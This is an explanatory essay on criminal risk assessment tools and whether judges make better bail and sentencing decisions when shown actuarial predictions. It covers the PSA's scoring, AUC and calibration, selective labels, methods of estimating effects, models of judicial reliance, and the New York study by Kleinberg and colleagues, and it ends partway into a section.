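# Do judges decide better when they are given actuarial risk predictions?

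## Criminal risk tools and the two questions asked about them

A criminal risk tool is a statistical instrument that turns recorded facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into a prediction of future misconduct, usually a missed court date or a new arrest. Another word for such predictions is actuarial, because insurers price risk in the same way, from the record of past cases. Judges and parole boards in many places see a tool's prediction before they decide whether someone goes home or stays in custody, though they remain free to disregard it. In a 2019 survey cited in APPR's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023), close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used a tool at the pretrial stage. (APPR, short for Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, is a national initiative that helps courts adopt one of the most widely used tools.)

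One question about these tools is whether they predict misconduct better than judges do. Another is whether judges decide better after seeing the predictions. The second question is harder to study, but it matters more for defendants because a judge, not a formula, decides their case.

### A bail hearing

A bail hearing is the short court appearance after an arrest at which a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes these hearings in a large mid-Atlantic city that began using a risk tool in the mid-2000s. The judge gets a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation and the facts used to calculate the scores. The report also includes the details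 of the charge, the defendant's race, gender and address, and any concerns a pretrial services officer has noted, but the formula uses none of this information.

In one redacted example, the defendant scored 5 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest, and the recommendation was release with in-person check-ins. But the same report described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering children. The officer wanted a harsher outcome, citing evidence of mental illness, the defendant's current release on similar charges, and a threat to a victim, a witness or the community.

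Judges in this city generally decide from the report, before hearing from the defendant or either lawyer. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, and the judge announces the decision. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as regular check-ins, set money bail, of which the defendant typically has to put down 10 percent, or order detention.

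Judges in other courts have more information. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied a courtroom in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. Hearings are often short, though. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, found that hearings in four Illinois counties typically took four to six minutes. Judges gave no reasons for 49 to 88 percent of their decisions, depending on the county. After Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023 and rewrote the rules, hearings at which the state sought detention had a median length of 10 to 30 minutes, and judges rarely made decisions without giving reasons.

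### What the law requires of the judge

Before trial the defendant is legally innocent. Siegler's *Freedom Denied* quotes the US Supreme Court's standard that "liberty is the norm" and detention before trial is a "carefully limited exception". The grounds for detention are mostly predictions about what the defendant would do if released. According to Imai and colleagues, Arizona and Iowa direct judges to weigh the risks of flight and new crime along with other factors, while the New York provision they cite covers only failure to appear. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact only as it bears on the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a failure to appear or a new arrest while awaiting trial. This narrow aim makes bail attractive to researchers because they can compare the decision with what the defendant went on to do.

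Sentencing is different because punishment also depends on what the offender has already done. *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article on the use of these tools by Virginia judges, traces the usual compromise to the legal scholar Norval Morris. Under what he called limiting retributivism, a sentence may not exceed what the offender deserves, but within that limit the judge may consider the risk of reoffending. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, adopted a similar approach in 2017 and recommended that states identify unusually low-risk offenders whom judges could spare prison. Virginia had already done so for drug and property crimes. A judge there who imprisons a low-risk thief may think the theft deserves prison, so she has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

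A parole board decides whether someone in prison may serve the rest of the sentence outside. The Parole Board of Canada's *Conditional Release Decision-Making* (2024) instructs board members to use a structured framework to work through all the relevant information, and then judge whether the case meets the criteria in the statute. A risk score can inform that judgment, but the members still have to apply the statutory criteria.

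### How a points-based tool works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013. It uses nine facts: age at the current arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, prior misdemeanor convictions, prior felony convictions, prior violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any past sentence to jail or prison. All nine come from official records, so a clerk can complete the assessment without meeting the defendant. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) forbids staff to use juvenile history or anything the defendant says in an interview.

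Each fact about a defendant is worth a number of points that depends on the outcome being predicted. Suppose police arrest a hypothetical 22-year-old for shoplifting while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. Under the tables in APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), his points add up as follows.

| Fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
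|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | level 4 of 6 | level 5 of 6 | no violence flag |

A second formula, which each jurisdiction writes, turns these results into a recommendation. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) uses a grid with one score along each side. The man's scores of 4 and 5 put him at monitoring level 3, which means a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had two fewer points, which would have lowered his new-arrest score to 4 and changed the recommendation to monthly contacts.

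If the charge were a serious assault, his first two scores would stay the same, because they do not depend on the current charge. His violence points would rise from 2 to 4, which triggers the flag. Under New Jersey's rules, a flag combined with a violent charge produces a recommendation against release. A murder charge produces that recommendation whatever the scores.

A recommendation therefore contains a lot of policy, and even the PSA's supporters disagree about that policy. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells courts to drop such frameworks. It advises against recommending detention or cash bail, automatically increasing the recommendation for serious charges, or coloring the high-risk cells orange or red, on the grounds that most people with high scores still succeed on release. New Jersey's November 2024 version keeps the detention recommendations, the increases and the red cells.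 When a judge departs from a recommendation (an override), she may accept the forecast completely but disagree with her state about how much risk is too much.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on these tools, concludes that most of those in use rest on older statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. The PSA's points appear to come from a logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how each fact shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The only real exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board, which averages the output of many decision trees. The simpler methods may perform nearly as well here, because complicated methods have few hidden patterns to find in a handful of inputs such as age and criminal record. Angelova and colleagues report that the simple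 scores used in the city they studied performed much like a modern learning algorithm.

### Measuring how well a tool predicts

A false positive is a person whom the tool marks as risky but who would have come to court and committed no crime if released. A false negative is a person whom it marks as safe but who then misses court or commits a crime. At a bail hearing, a false positive harms the defendant, who may spend weeks in jail, while a false negative harms the public.

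The PSA's violence flag shows how these errors can pile up. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico. The rates they report imply roughly these counts:

| | New violent arrest | No new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 176 | 1,212 |
| No flag | 446 | 9,038 |

About seven in eight flagged defendants had no violent arrest, and the flag missed some 70 percent of the defendants who had one. Its accuracy, the share of all cases it got right, works out at about 85 percent, but a rule of never flagging anybody would have been right 94 percent of the time. Violent arrests were rare, and accuracy in this sense is close to useless for judging predictions of rare events.

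Error counts also depend on where the line between risky and safe falls. Lowering it makes the tool flag more future offenders and more harmless people. Statistics can describe this tradeoff but cannot determine which side of it to prefer. Researchers therefore like a measure that does not depend on the line, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to fail than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

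*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence on six pretrial tools, including the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. In New Mexico, the PSA's AUCs were 0.713 for failure to appear, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for the violence flag. By the field's conventions, an AUC above 0.71 is good. That label seems generous, because a tool at that level still ranks almost three in ten pairs of defendants in the wrong order. The scores do separate defendants, though. In New Mexico, 90 percent of those at level 1 for failure to appear made their court dates, and the share fell at each level, to 50 percent at level 5 and 48.5 percent at level 6.

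An AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. It doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted frequencies match actual ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 percent of the people it assigns a 10 percent risk should go on to fail. Halving every probability from such a tool would leave the order of defendants and the AUC unchanged, but a judge who took the numbers at face value would badly underestimate the danger. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found that most validation studies of sentencing tools reported neither calibration nor the rates of false positives and false negatives.

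The outcome data are also flawed, because police never hear of many crimes and arrests depend partly on where officers are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in results about failure to appear, which courts record themselves.

### Does it predict, does it predict better, does it help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who consider the effects of these tools on decisions modest at most, organize the research with simple notation. Y is what the defendant will do. The tool's prediction, f(X), depends only on the recorded facts, X. The judge sees X and also has private information, U, which consists of case-specific facts that never enter the tool's data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. She is also influenced by noise, ε, which includes the defendant's manner, her own fatigue, and anything vivid that predicts little. Her prediction is therefore g(X, U, ε).

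Research on predictive validity measures how close f(X) comes to Y, as the AUCs above do. Other studies test whether f(X) or g(X, U, ε) comes closer to Y. Either could, since U helps the judge and ε hurts her. A third group of studies compares decisions instead of predictions, looking at those judges make alone and those they make with the tool. Some researchers add the decisions that would result if the tool decided alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares all three.

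A risk tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than the judge. It can also predict better than the judge without changing her decisions, because she ignores it or follows it only in easy cases where she would have decided the same way anyway. The predictive gain is the number of errors a court would avoid if the tool's ranking of cases replaced the judge's. The decision gain is the improvement that actually occurs when the judge sees the tool's output and still makes the decision. One reason to expect a gap between the two is that judges may be most skeptical of a tool in exactly the cases where it has the greatest advantage over them. A tool's AUC cannot confirm or refute this hypothesis, because it does not measure how judges use predictions.

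### How researchers get at the answers

Comparisons of judges with risk tools face the selective labels problem. Pretrial misconduct can only happen on release, so nobody learns what detained defendants would have done. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the PSA's developers began with 1,515,051 cases and kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was released at some point. Detained people may not have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something outside the score, such as a threat to a witness. Angelova and colleagues tried assuming first that every detained defendant would have behaved and then that every one would have offended. Under that approach, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could lie anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic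 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a single answer only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved.

A randomized trial is the cleanest way to learn whether a tool changes decisions. In Dane County, the judge received the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit, so the two sets of cases otherwise differed only by chance. Few courts have agreed to such a trial, so most studies use a substitute.

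One way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved on release is to use the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges. Many courts assign cases by rotation, which makes judges' caseloads comparable, almost as random assignment would. Some judges are far more lenient than others, so researchers can observe how the sort of defendants whom strict judges detain behave when lenient judges release them. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released about 22 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform*. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a 2017 method, called contraction, that uses these differences. A researcher starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and hypothetically detains the riskiest, in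 order of the tool's scores, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researcher then compares misconduct among the remaining defendants with misconduct among those the stricter judge released. The method cannot estimate how defendants whom every judge detains would behave, so for them researchers have to extrapolate from the trend across judges or test a range of assumptions.

Regression discontinuity compares people just either side of a score cutoff. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the recommendation changes from release to detention when the new-arrest score rises from 5 to 6. Defendants just either side of that cutoff are much alike apart from the recommendation, so it probably causes any sudden jump in how judges treat them. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff. Virginia's sentencing tool also has a cutoff, below which it recommends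 an alternative to prison. The design measures a recommendation's effect on borderline cases and provides little evidence about defendants far from the cutoff.

Difference-in-differences compares changes in courts that adopt a tool with changes in courts that do not. Suppose release rates in one county rise from 60 to 68 percent after it adopts a tool, while rates in a neighboring county without one rise from 60 to 65 percent over the same period. The neighbor's 5-point rise serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is the remaining 3 points. This assumes that rates in both counties would have risen by the same amount without the tool, which nobody can observe directly. Courts also seldom change one thing at a time. APPR advises using the PSA "in combination with other pretrial improvements", and where a county follows that advice,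 the 3 points measure the combined effect of the tool and the other changes.

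## Why a better prediction may not produce a better decision

Even if a court's risk tool ranks defendants better than its judges do, showing a judge the scores will improve her decisions only if she learns something new from them. What she learns then has to change her decisions in cases where the tool is right and she would have been wrong. She also has to be trying to influence the outcome that the tool predicts, or fewer prediction errors won't mean better decisions.

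### Learning something new and acting on it

A judge already has much of the information that goes into a risk score, such as the defendant's age and whether he missed a court date last year, so the tool helps only if it weighs those facts better than she does. Some tools offer little help. When Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared New York City judges' decisions with an algorithm's in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the judges had a six-item checklist that covered such things as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and any open cases. About 11 percent of felony defendants in the city missed court, with rates of 7 percent among those recommended for release on a promise to return and 16 percent among those not recommended. The judges seem to have put only modest weight on the checklist, perhaps because it was only modestly accurate.

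A more informative score can also leave the decision unchanged. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who weighs two possible mistakes. Let R be the harm from releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and D the harm from detaining someone who would have done neither. If the judge puts the risk of misconduct at p, the expected harm is pR from release and (1 − p)D from detention. The two are equal when p is D/(D + R), so she releases defendants up to that cutoff and detains the rest. A judge who thinks a mistaken release is four times as bad as a mistaken detention has a cutoff of 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If a score lowers her estimate for one defendant from 60 percent to 30 percent, she still detains him because his risk remains above her cutoff.

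A small revision to a judge's risk estimate changes her decision only if it was already close, and she would see little to gain from switching a close call. The big gains come when the score is far from her own estimate. In those cases she also has the most reason to suspect that the prediction leaves something out, which is one way the skepticism described earlier could arise without prejudice against statistics.

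### The gain formula

Take only the cases in which the judge, deciding alone, would disagree with the tool. Let b be the number of errors avoided, on average, by following the tool in a given kind of case, and let c be the chance that the judge follows it. Where the tool is worse than the judge, b is negative. The average gain per disagreement is

E[cb] = E[c]E[b] + Cov(c, b)

E is the average over all the disagreements. The first term, E[c]E[b], is what the gain would be if judges followed the tool equally often in every kind of case. The covariance, Cov(c, b), accounts for their following it more often in some kinds of cases than in others. It is positive if they tend to follow the tool where following helps most, and negative if they resist it most in those cases.

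Here is an invented example with 200 disagreements.

| Tool's advantage | Cases | Errors avoided per case by following | How often judges follow | Errors actually avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 150 | 0.05 | 60% | 4.5 |
| Large | 50 | 0.30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| All cases | 200 | 0.1125 | 47.5% | 6.0 |

Full compliance would avoid 22.5 errors, 7.5 in the small-advantage cases and 15 in the others. The judges avoid 6.0. If they followed the tool at the same overall rate, but equally often in both groups of cases, they would avoid about 10.7. The difference of 4.7 errors is the covariance term multiplied by 200 cases.

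The judges in this invented court follow the tool 95 times. If they had followed it in 50 large-advantage cases and 45 others, they would have avoided 17.25 errors. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Here, following the tool too rarely accounts for 5.25 of the errors the judges failed to avoid (22.5 minus 17.25), and following it in the wrong cases accounts for 11.25 (17.25 minus 6.0). A chief judge who saw only the 47.5 percent compliance rate would probably urge her colleagues to follow the tool more often, which would address the smaller of the two losses.

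Court records don't include b, but the New York data give some idea of where it was large. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate algorithm to predict whether judges would jail a defendant. Nearly all defendants with a low predicted risk of missing court had a similar, low chance of jail. Among high-risk defendants the chances varied widely, and judges treated some of them as if they were low-risk. Much of the room for improvement was therefore among high-risk defendants, and a low c there would greatly reduce the gains. However, the judges never saw this algorithm's predictions, so we cannot tell from the data how often they would have followed them. Kleinberg and colleagues accordingly describe their estimates of the possible gains as a base case, which bad overrides would reduce and good ones would increase.

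### Private information

Judges don't choose at random among cases that look the same in the records, although the table is based on that assumption. A judge with good information that isn't in the records can make better decisions than one who always follows the predictions.

In another invented example, a judge and a tool disagree about releasing 20 defendants with the same recorded facts. The tool is right about 12 of them and the judge about 8. Following the tool every time would correct 12 of her errors and introduce 8, for a net gain of 4. But if she has heard relevant information in six of the eight cases where she is right, such as a threat to a witness, and rejects the tool's prediction only in those six, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 2, for a net gain of 10. A colleague who also followed the tool 70 percent of the time, but chose the six exceptions at random, would have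 an average net gain of 2.8.

The formula still holds if we count b case by case, since the well-informed judge then has a strongly positive covariance, but a researcher who has only the recorded facts cannot count b that way. Private information also worsens the selective labels problem. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, judges detain every young defendant with a gang tattoo that the data don't record, so releasing all young defendants looks safer than it is.

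*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online game in which 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The game deliberately gave players a fact the algorithm lacked, which was the job each applicant wanted. The algorithm had the applicant's personality type. A perfectly rational decision-maker could get 76 percent of decisions right with either fact alone. Players without advice got 69.5 percent right. Players advised by the algorithm that would have made the best decisions on its own got 76.2 percent right.

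Players did better with a different algorithm. They knew that every applicant for an engineering job was good, so this algorithm left out engineers and gave the best advice on everyone else. Players who used it got 81.6 percent right, more than unaided players or the best algorithm alone, and they went against its advice more often (25.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.7 percent). They did so well partly because they knew from the game exactly which information the algorithm lacked. A judge seldom knows so clearly what a tool leaves out, and the facts only she knows rarely settle a case as an engineering application did.

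Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges' private information is useful by comparing New York judges with the algorithm that imitated them. The algorithm used only recorded facts, so it left out anything else that had influenced a judge in a particular case. If those other things were useful, real judges should have done better than the imitation, but they did worse. The second most lenient fifth of judges had a detention rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, and cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. The imitation could have achieved the same cut by raising the detention rate 4.7 points. Imitations of single judges also outperformed the real ones, so the advantage did not come only from averaging many judges' opinions.

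That is good evidence that the unrecorded factors did more harm than good on average. Some of these factors may still be useful, and some judges may use them well. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges in the city they studied did better than the tool when they overrode it.

### Omitted payoffs

A judge's refusal to follow the tool may lead to more misconduct and still not be an error. Kleinberg and colleagues warn about omitted payoffs, which are aims of the judge that the tool does not predict. Sentencing involves many such aims, since judges weigh desert and deterrence as well as risk. Virginia judges who give lighter sentences to young offenders with high scores may accept the prediction but think that youth lessens blame. The gain formula would count their refusals as errors, because b covers only the outcome that the tool predicts.

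Bail decisions have fewer omitted payoffs, but they do have some. According to *Judge AI* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, many New York judges considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety even though the statute covered only flight risk, which partly explains why the algorithm did better than they did. Those judges were making mistakes by the statute's standard, but someone who thinks public safety belongs in a bail decision would judge the same releases and detentions differently.

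Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this problem by looking at other outcomes. In their simulation, releasing the same number of defendants but ranking them by flight risk would also have reduced new arrests by 11.1 percent and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent. If judges had been accepting more missed court appearances in order to prevent crime, they should have done better than the algorithm at preventing it, so concern about crime cannot explain much of the gap.

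Kleinberg and colleagues could not run the same check for defendants' jobs and families, which were missing from their data. Instead they cited a 1981 trial in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted misconduct. Those judges' decisions moved toward the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims correctly would have had no reason to change their decisions. This kind of evidence is valuable because people can justify almost any refusal to follow a prediction after the fact by citing an aim that nobody measured. But the inference is not certain, since a judge might follow a guideline simply because departing from it could get her into trouble.

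### When a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

In McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 model, a recommendation affects the judge in two ways. It gives her information, which changes her estimate of the risk, and it sets a default, which makes a mistake worse for her personally if she went against the recommendation. If she releases a man against a recommendation to detain him and he attacks someone, she will have to explain herself. The added harm to her could come from audits or public anger. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and they measure both from the recommended action.

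The judge with a 20 percent cutoff assigns a penalty of 1 to a mistaken detention and 4 to a mistaken release. If a mistaken release carries an additional penalty of 3 when the tool recommended detention, her cutoff in those cases drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 3), or 12.5 percent. If she puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent after taking the recommendation into account, she now detains someone she would have released under her old cutoff. A similar penalty could apply when she detains someone against a recommendation to release, which would raise her cutoff in those cases. McLaughlin and Spiess expect that penalty to be smaller in practice because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside.

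In a formal model where judges face penalties for departing from recommendations, larger penalties lead them to follow recommendations at least as often and never improve decisions from society's point of view. The penalties can lead a judge to ignore private information that she should have used. In some settings, giving any recommendation is worse than giving none. Without the penalties, a recommendation can't make decisions worse on average if the judge understands it correctly, because it only adds to her information.

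In one of their examples, the judge sees one random number between 0 and 1, the tool uses another, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention when its number is above one half. With mistakes weighted 1 and 4 as before, a judge deciding alone does best by releasing only when her number is 0.2 or less, which gives an average loss of 0.40 per case. If she also gets the tool's recommendation and can ignore it without penalty, the loss falls to 0.20. If the penalty is so severe that she never releases anyone against a recommendation to detain, the loss is 0.225. Most of the benefit survives in this case because the tool's number is as informative as hers. With a weaker tool and the same penalty, she could easily do worse than she would alone.

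In the gain formula, the penalty raises c for all recommendations to detain, including those where the judge's private information makes b negative. This is close to the opposite of the worry about skeptical judges, but a court could have both problems if its judges were quick to accept recommendations to detain and slow to accept recommendations to release. There is some evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that Kentucky judges became more lenient after lenient recommendations were added to scores they already had. Experiments with hypothetical cases suggest that seeing a score may also lead people to give risk more weight than their other aims.

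Another possible remedy under this model is to withhold the recommendation when the tool is unsure. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if withholding it carries no penalty, some rule of this kind does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone. This result assumes that the judge and society agree on how bad each of the two mistakes is in itself. If a judge cares far more than the law allows about avoiding a mistaken release, pressure to follow recommendations might improve her decisions even though it leads her to disregard some of what she knows.

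### How people do with AI advice in general

People outside the courts also get less from predictions than they could. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, and beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better.

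For courts that must leave the decision to a judge, the relevant comparison is between people using AI and people alone, and the result is encouraging. Where the AI was better than people, people using it did worse than the AI alone, which fits the idea that people waste much of a tool's advantage. This doesn't confirm that judges resist a tool most in the cases where its advantage is largest, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared whole tasks, not the cases within a task. The participants also included students, online workers and doctors, few of whom had anything like a judge's responsibilities.

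Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they managed 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the AI was again 73 percent accurate, but together they reached 90 percent. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports a similar link between making accurate forecasts and recognizing when a model will help. If that holds for judges, those who predict risk least accurately on their own may also be the worst at recognizing when to rely on an actuarial prediction.

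Practice might help judges use predictions better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that in most of the experiments, participants never learned how their decisions had turned out. Experiments that gave this feedback tended to show better combined human–AI performance, though the evidence is tentative. A bail judge gets lopsided feedback. She may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after she overrode a recommendation to detain him, but if she detains someone against a recommendation to release, she will never find out whether the tool was right.

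## Comparisons of the tool's predictions with judges' decisions

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The formulas matched or beat the experts in nearly all of them, and most later research has found the same. Kleinberg and colleagues call this early work visionary but think its evidence is hard to judge, mainly because it ignored the selective labels problem. A study of hiring that looks only at people who got the job, for example, leaves out everyone the expert turned away.

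They tried to do better in their own study of bail in New York City, which is probably the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm.

### The New York data and the algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues started with 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. They excluded cases in which no judge made a release decision either because the police had let the person go with a ticket or because the case ended at the first hearing. This left 758,027 cases. They set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check, trained the algorithm on four-fifths of the rest and tested it on the other fifth.

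Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court, so the algorithm predicted only that. For convenience, the paper calls this outcome "crime", so its headline reductions in New York "crime" are reductions in missed court dates.

The algorithm consists of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and gives each resulting group a risk. Gradient boosting builds the trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up the results. A model with too many trees fits quirks in its data that don't recur in new cases, so the researchers chose the number and depth of the trees by checking which settings predicted best on cases they had held back. The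 inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including past missed court dates, but not race or sex.

The algorithm's AUC was 0.707, which is unremarkable. The PSA did about as well on the same outcome in New Mexico, though the two groups of defendants differ too much for a close comparison. The AUC alone can't show whether the algorithm could improve on New York's judges, because that also depends on how well the judges already rank defendants by risk. If they released people at random, for example, even a weak ranking would help.

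### Lenient judges and strict judges

The algorithm predicted that 62.6 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants would miss court. Judges released 48.5 percent of that group, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court, nearly four times the average for released defendants. This rate is a little below the prediction, so perhaps the judges had some success in picking out the safer members of the group. Police rearrested 62.7 percent of those released, including 4.8 percent for murder, rape or robbery.

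A judge might know all this and still release such people because she thinks jail before trial is too harmful to justify even at a 56 percent risk. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. If the judges ranked defendants by risk as the algorithm did and differed only in how much risk they would tolerate, the additional people a stricter judge detains should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

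The researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, year, month and day of the week, where the assignment of cases was quasi-random, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 of every 100 defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 fewer. The 6.6 additional defendants detained could all have come from the riskiest 12 percent, but only about 2.2 did. The others were spread across the rest of the risk range.

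| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Additional detentions per 100 defendants | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth, actual decisions | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, same fall in missed dates | 2.8 | 9.9% |
| Algorithm, same number of detentions | 6.6 | 20.1% |

The stricter groups show much the same pattern. On average, the other four-fifths of judges detained 13.0 more of every 100 defendants than the most lenient fifth did, and cut missed court dates by 18.7 percent. Detaining defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same cut by detaining 6.3 more of every 100.

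This part of the study is convincing because it doesn't require guessing how detained people would have behaved. The algorithm only adds detentions to those the lenient judges had already made, and the people it adds were in fact released, so their behavior is known. But the lenient judges might have been unusually good at spotting dangers that the records miss. The people they released would then be safer than their records suggested, and the algorithm's results would reflect the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a version of the algorithm only on people the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict the behavior of people whom stricter judges released. If the lenient judges had special skill, the predicted risks would have been too low, but they were about right.

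### The simulated gains

Kleinberg and colleagues then estimated the effects of two possible policies, assuming that judges always complied. One policy would warn judges who are about to release a high-risk defendant. With the warning set at a risk threshold that the researchers inferred from the second most lenient fifth of judges, detention would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8 percent.

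The best-known figures come from the other policy, called re-ranking. The algorithm ranks all defendants by risk, and the court releases as many as it does now, starting with the lowest-risk. Missed court dates fall by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could keep the number of missed dates the same and cut the share of defendants it detains from 26.4 to 15.4 percent, a fall of about 42 percent. The algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads.

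Unlike the warning, re-ranking releases some people whom judges had detained, so the selective labels problem returns. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would have missed court as often as released defendants with similar records. That is too optimistic if judges had detained them for good reasons that the records don't show. So the researchers also tried the extreme assumption that everyone the most lenient judges would detain was certain to miss court. Under that assumption, re-ranking would still reduce missed dates by about 14 percent (58.3 percent of the original reduction) or detention by about 19 percent (44.2 percent of the original reduction). The gains therefore seem robust, though the headline figures could be about twice the true ones.

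A version of the algorithm built on national data also did better than judges. In 151,461 felony cases from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, re-ranking defendants by predicted risk would have reduced pretrial misconduct by 18.8 percent at the same release rate, or detention by 24.5 percent at the same rate of misconduct. This evidence is weaker because the data don't identify the judges, so researchers can't compare lenient judges with strict ones.

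### Where the judges went wrong

Most of the simulated gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released. Re-ranking is like a series of swaps in which the court detains the riskiest person still free and releases the safest person still in jail. Partway through the series, the people being released were riskier than the average defendant, but the swaps still added to the gain because the people detained in their place were much riskier.

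New York's judges released more than 90 percent of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk and had the most trouble with those at the highest risk. That isn't what one would expect from research on other professions. School principals, for example, can identify their best and worst teachers but have trouble telling apart those in the middle.

In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another pattern in the New York findings, which he called current offense bias. Judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and too harsh with low-risk people whose current charge was serious. This bias would help a man charged with shoplifting who has missed court six times, for example, and hurt someone charged with robbery who has a clean record. A framework like New Jersey's, which can toughen the recommendation when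 the charge is serious, may reintroduce this bias.

A judge could object that a serious charge is a reason for caution in its own right. That is an argument about omitted payoffs.

### Whether other aims could explain the mistakes

Besides checking that their algorithm would also have reduced new arrests, Kleinberg and colleagues tested several other explanations.

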